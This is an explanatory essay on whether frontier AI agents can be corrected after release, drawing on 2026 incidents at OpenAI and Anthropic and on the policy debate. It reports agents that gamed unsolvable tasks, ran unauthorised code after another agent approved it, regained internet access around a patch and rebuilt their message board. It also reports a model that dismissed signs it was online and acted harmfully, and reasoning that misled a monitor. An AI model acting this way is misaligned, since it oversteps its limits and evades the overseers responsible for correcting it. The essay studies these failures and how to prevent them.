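Suppose a company cuts its response time from 68 days to 34. Harm that accrues at a steady rate falls by half, while harm that doubles every week (an invented rate) falls by a factor of about 30. OpenAI now tells staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For fast-growing harm, that rule could prevent more harm than a much better repair that takes a month.

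Failures were also less isolated than they looked. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues on its side had led to similar incidents with several developers' models. Insurers worry about correlated losses because copies of one model can also fail together. In OpenAI's tests, agents passed mistakes to one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. But copies do not always act alike, and some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to join.

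One of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Less capable agents provide warnings because they do some harm and get caught. A more capable agent might reveal nothing until it can do great harm. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and companies may well get further warnings, but two months of missed signals in 2026 are a reason to doubt that they will use them well.

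### How well a developer can fix the fault

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways. OpenAI is now rewarding models in training when they recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. A vendor could likewise train a purchasing agent by rewarding it for stopping or asking for clarification when it cannot find cartons at the permitted price.

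Unlike ordinary software flaws, however, agents can look for a way around a patch. In its first repair after the July outage, OpenAI blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. It reported the rebuild complete on 8 July, but the agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board the same day.

Anthropic's models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and to keep pursuing their task despite possible harm. This problem was harder to trace. The company found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, although additional alignment training reduced the tendency to misread evidence. It then simulated the scenario that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

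This improvement reflects how much faster AI models are replaced than cars. The average car on American roads is nearly 13 years old, whereas GPT-4o spent less than two years in ChatGPT. A faulty hosted model may be replaced in the ordinary course of upgrades before a carmaker would have reached half the owners in a recall. But the newer Claude models still had the fault, and if a single failure of a newer model could do more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a failure of an older one, the fall from 80% to 30% would not reduce the expected harm. Anthropic also cautions that the figures may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models always described the setting, correctly, as simulated before they acted.

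Replacing models quickly also makes their failures harder to investigate. Anthropic had not yet studied its January incident as closely as the others, partly because it involved an early version of an older model with different training. A registry of artificial hips can collect evidence for years while surgeons keep using the same design, but an AI developer may have replaced its model twice before anyone understands the first one's failures.

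Developers can prevent harm without fixing the model itself. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise its infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current monitors, AI systems that read agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's safeguards for coding agents would have blocked two of its three main incidents. These are strong results, but the companies got them after learning what had gone wrong. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

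AI also makes it possible to run investigations too large for people to do themselves. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At ten minutes each, a person would take more than 750 working years to review them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. METR also relied heavily on AI to read OpenAI's transcripts, and described its AI assistants as often unreliable. For now, AI review is a good way to decide which transcripts people should read, but weak evidence that there were no other incidents.

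The knowledge needed for a fix can also be split between companies, as Reed and colleagues warned. Anthropic wrote the instructions saying that Claude had no internet access, Irregular built the test environment, and neither knew the connection was open. The purchasing agent's vendor and its model's developer could similarly misunderstand each other about who checks for inflated quotes.

### Managing without a more capable agent

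Most companies could still manage without their agents, but the companies that would have to repair the most capable models are already among the most dependent on AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies.

Such a company could have to repair a suspended model without its best programming tool. It could use an older model, but that model may share the fault or be poor at analyzing the new one. The five assumptions are therefore connected, because if users cannot manage without the agent, its maker may not be able to build a fix quickly either. OpenAI's pause is moderately reassuring because the company kept operating, although it moved staff to security and alignment work and delayed its research at significant cost.

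Withdrawing capable agents could also hurt the people defending against other agents. A hospital might use a hosted agent to find and patch weaknesses while criminals use a downloaded model to exploit them. If a regulator suspended the hosted agent, only the hospital would lose its tool. Amodei expects carefully built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. A regulator would avoid much of this problem by letting defenders keep narrow access during a suspension, as the US government eventually did with Mythos 5.

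### Doubts inside the companies

Some people who work closely with the most powerful models doubt that correcting them after release will work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Internal tests had shown that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

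Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access through narrower products for science, mathematics or business. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

Mills' sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check how many of their colleagues agree. But the report fits what the companies have published. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the year's incidents support that, since OpenAI's research model and one of Anthropic's both did damage without ever having customers.

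Keeping a model internal limits the number of users, prevents ordinary businesses from becoming dependent on it, and leaves the developer able to stop every copy. But it removes most of the outsiders who might report a fault, such as the users who noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself would need to replace those reports by monitoring its own staff's use and letting outside investigators see the results.

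### Correction before or after release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed case for adapting as problems appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, is transformative but slow to spread because people and institutions take time to change, which leaves time to learn. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it whatever a particular model does. Email filters, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

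They recommend monitoring, limits on permissions, and other protections that engineers already use, and they want stricter rules where mistakes are dangerous. But they object to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that this would concentrate power and make many products depend on the same few models, so that one weakness could affect them all.

The evidence on adoption supports these precedents, since few companies have rebuilt their work around agents. The incidents partly support them too. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Gary Marcus wants agents recalled, but he made a similar criticism of OpenAI in a PBS interview with Brangham and Norris, saying the company had neglected basic isolation and monitoring. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption, and Hugging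 Face had to deal with a model that no business had adopted.

Others hold that adequate safeguards must come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on their first critical try with a dangerously capable system, because people may not survive to learn from a failure. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. On this view, a good record of correcting weaker agents is little evidence about the first agent that can prevent its own correction.

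Amodei takes a position between these two. He wants companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up, but he distinguishes this pacing from halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and has begun.
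2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of agents. He thinks researchers can now learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because of AI's benefits. He proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of development, and "speed limits"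 on AI that builds its own successors. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### The disagreement underneath

These positions overlap more than the arguments between their supporters suggest. All of them allow for safeguards before release, and adapting to problems does not exclude monitoring afterwards. They differ mainly about what a delay would achieve and how bad an uncorrected failure could be. Suppose a delay of *m* months costs society *b* a month in lost benefits and reduces the chance of a serious failure from *q*<sub>0</sub> to *q*<sub>1</sub>. Let *L* be the harm such a failure would do after everyone had tried to correct it. The delay is worthwhile when:

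(*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*L* > *bm*

Suppose a three-month delay costs $2 billion a month and cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 1%. The delay is worthwhile if *L*, the loss from a failure, exceeds $600 billion. A fault in a purchasing agent would never justify it. Damage on the scale Amodei fears from a botnet might, and an irreversible failure almost certainly would.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect many layers of defence to limit *L*. They also think people learn about a technology largely by using it, so a delay in the laboratory may not reduce the chance of failure much. Yudkowsky thinks *L* could include everyone's life, which makes almost any cost of delay acceptable. Amodei's argument is mostly about *q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>. He believes a month of safety research now achieves far more than it would have in 2023.

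The five assumptions determine how large *L* is. If developers can see a failure early, stop every copy and repair the fault while customers use something else, *L* stays small and correction after release is a sensible policy. These conditions fit a hosted purchasing agent fairly well, but they fit poorly for an agent that can recognise a test, spread to other computers and work around a repair within a day. The research model at OpenAI showed the last ability, although people still stopped it.

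People also disagree about who should judge these quantities. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay through lost sales, but outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. The European Commission has a different objection. Its spokesperson said, when asked about Amodei's proposal, that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, according to Soares.

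Amodei's evaluators and proposed laws would partly address Karpf's concern by giving outsiders information and eventually legal authority. The OpenAI investigation shows why outsiders need both. METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, received more than a thousand full transcripts and took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from the exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's invitation can learn a lot about a failure, but they cannot make the company delay its next model.
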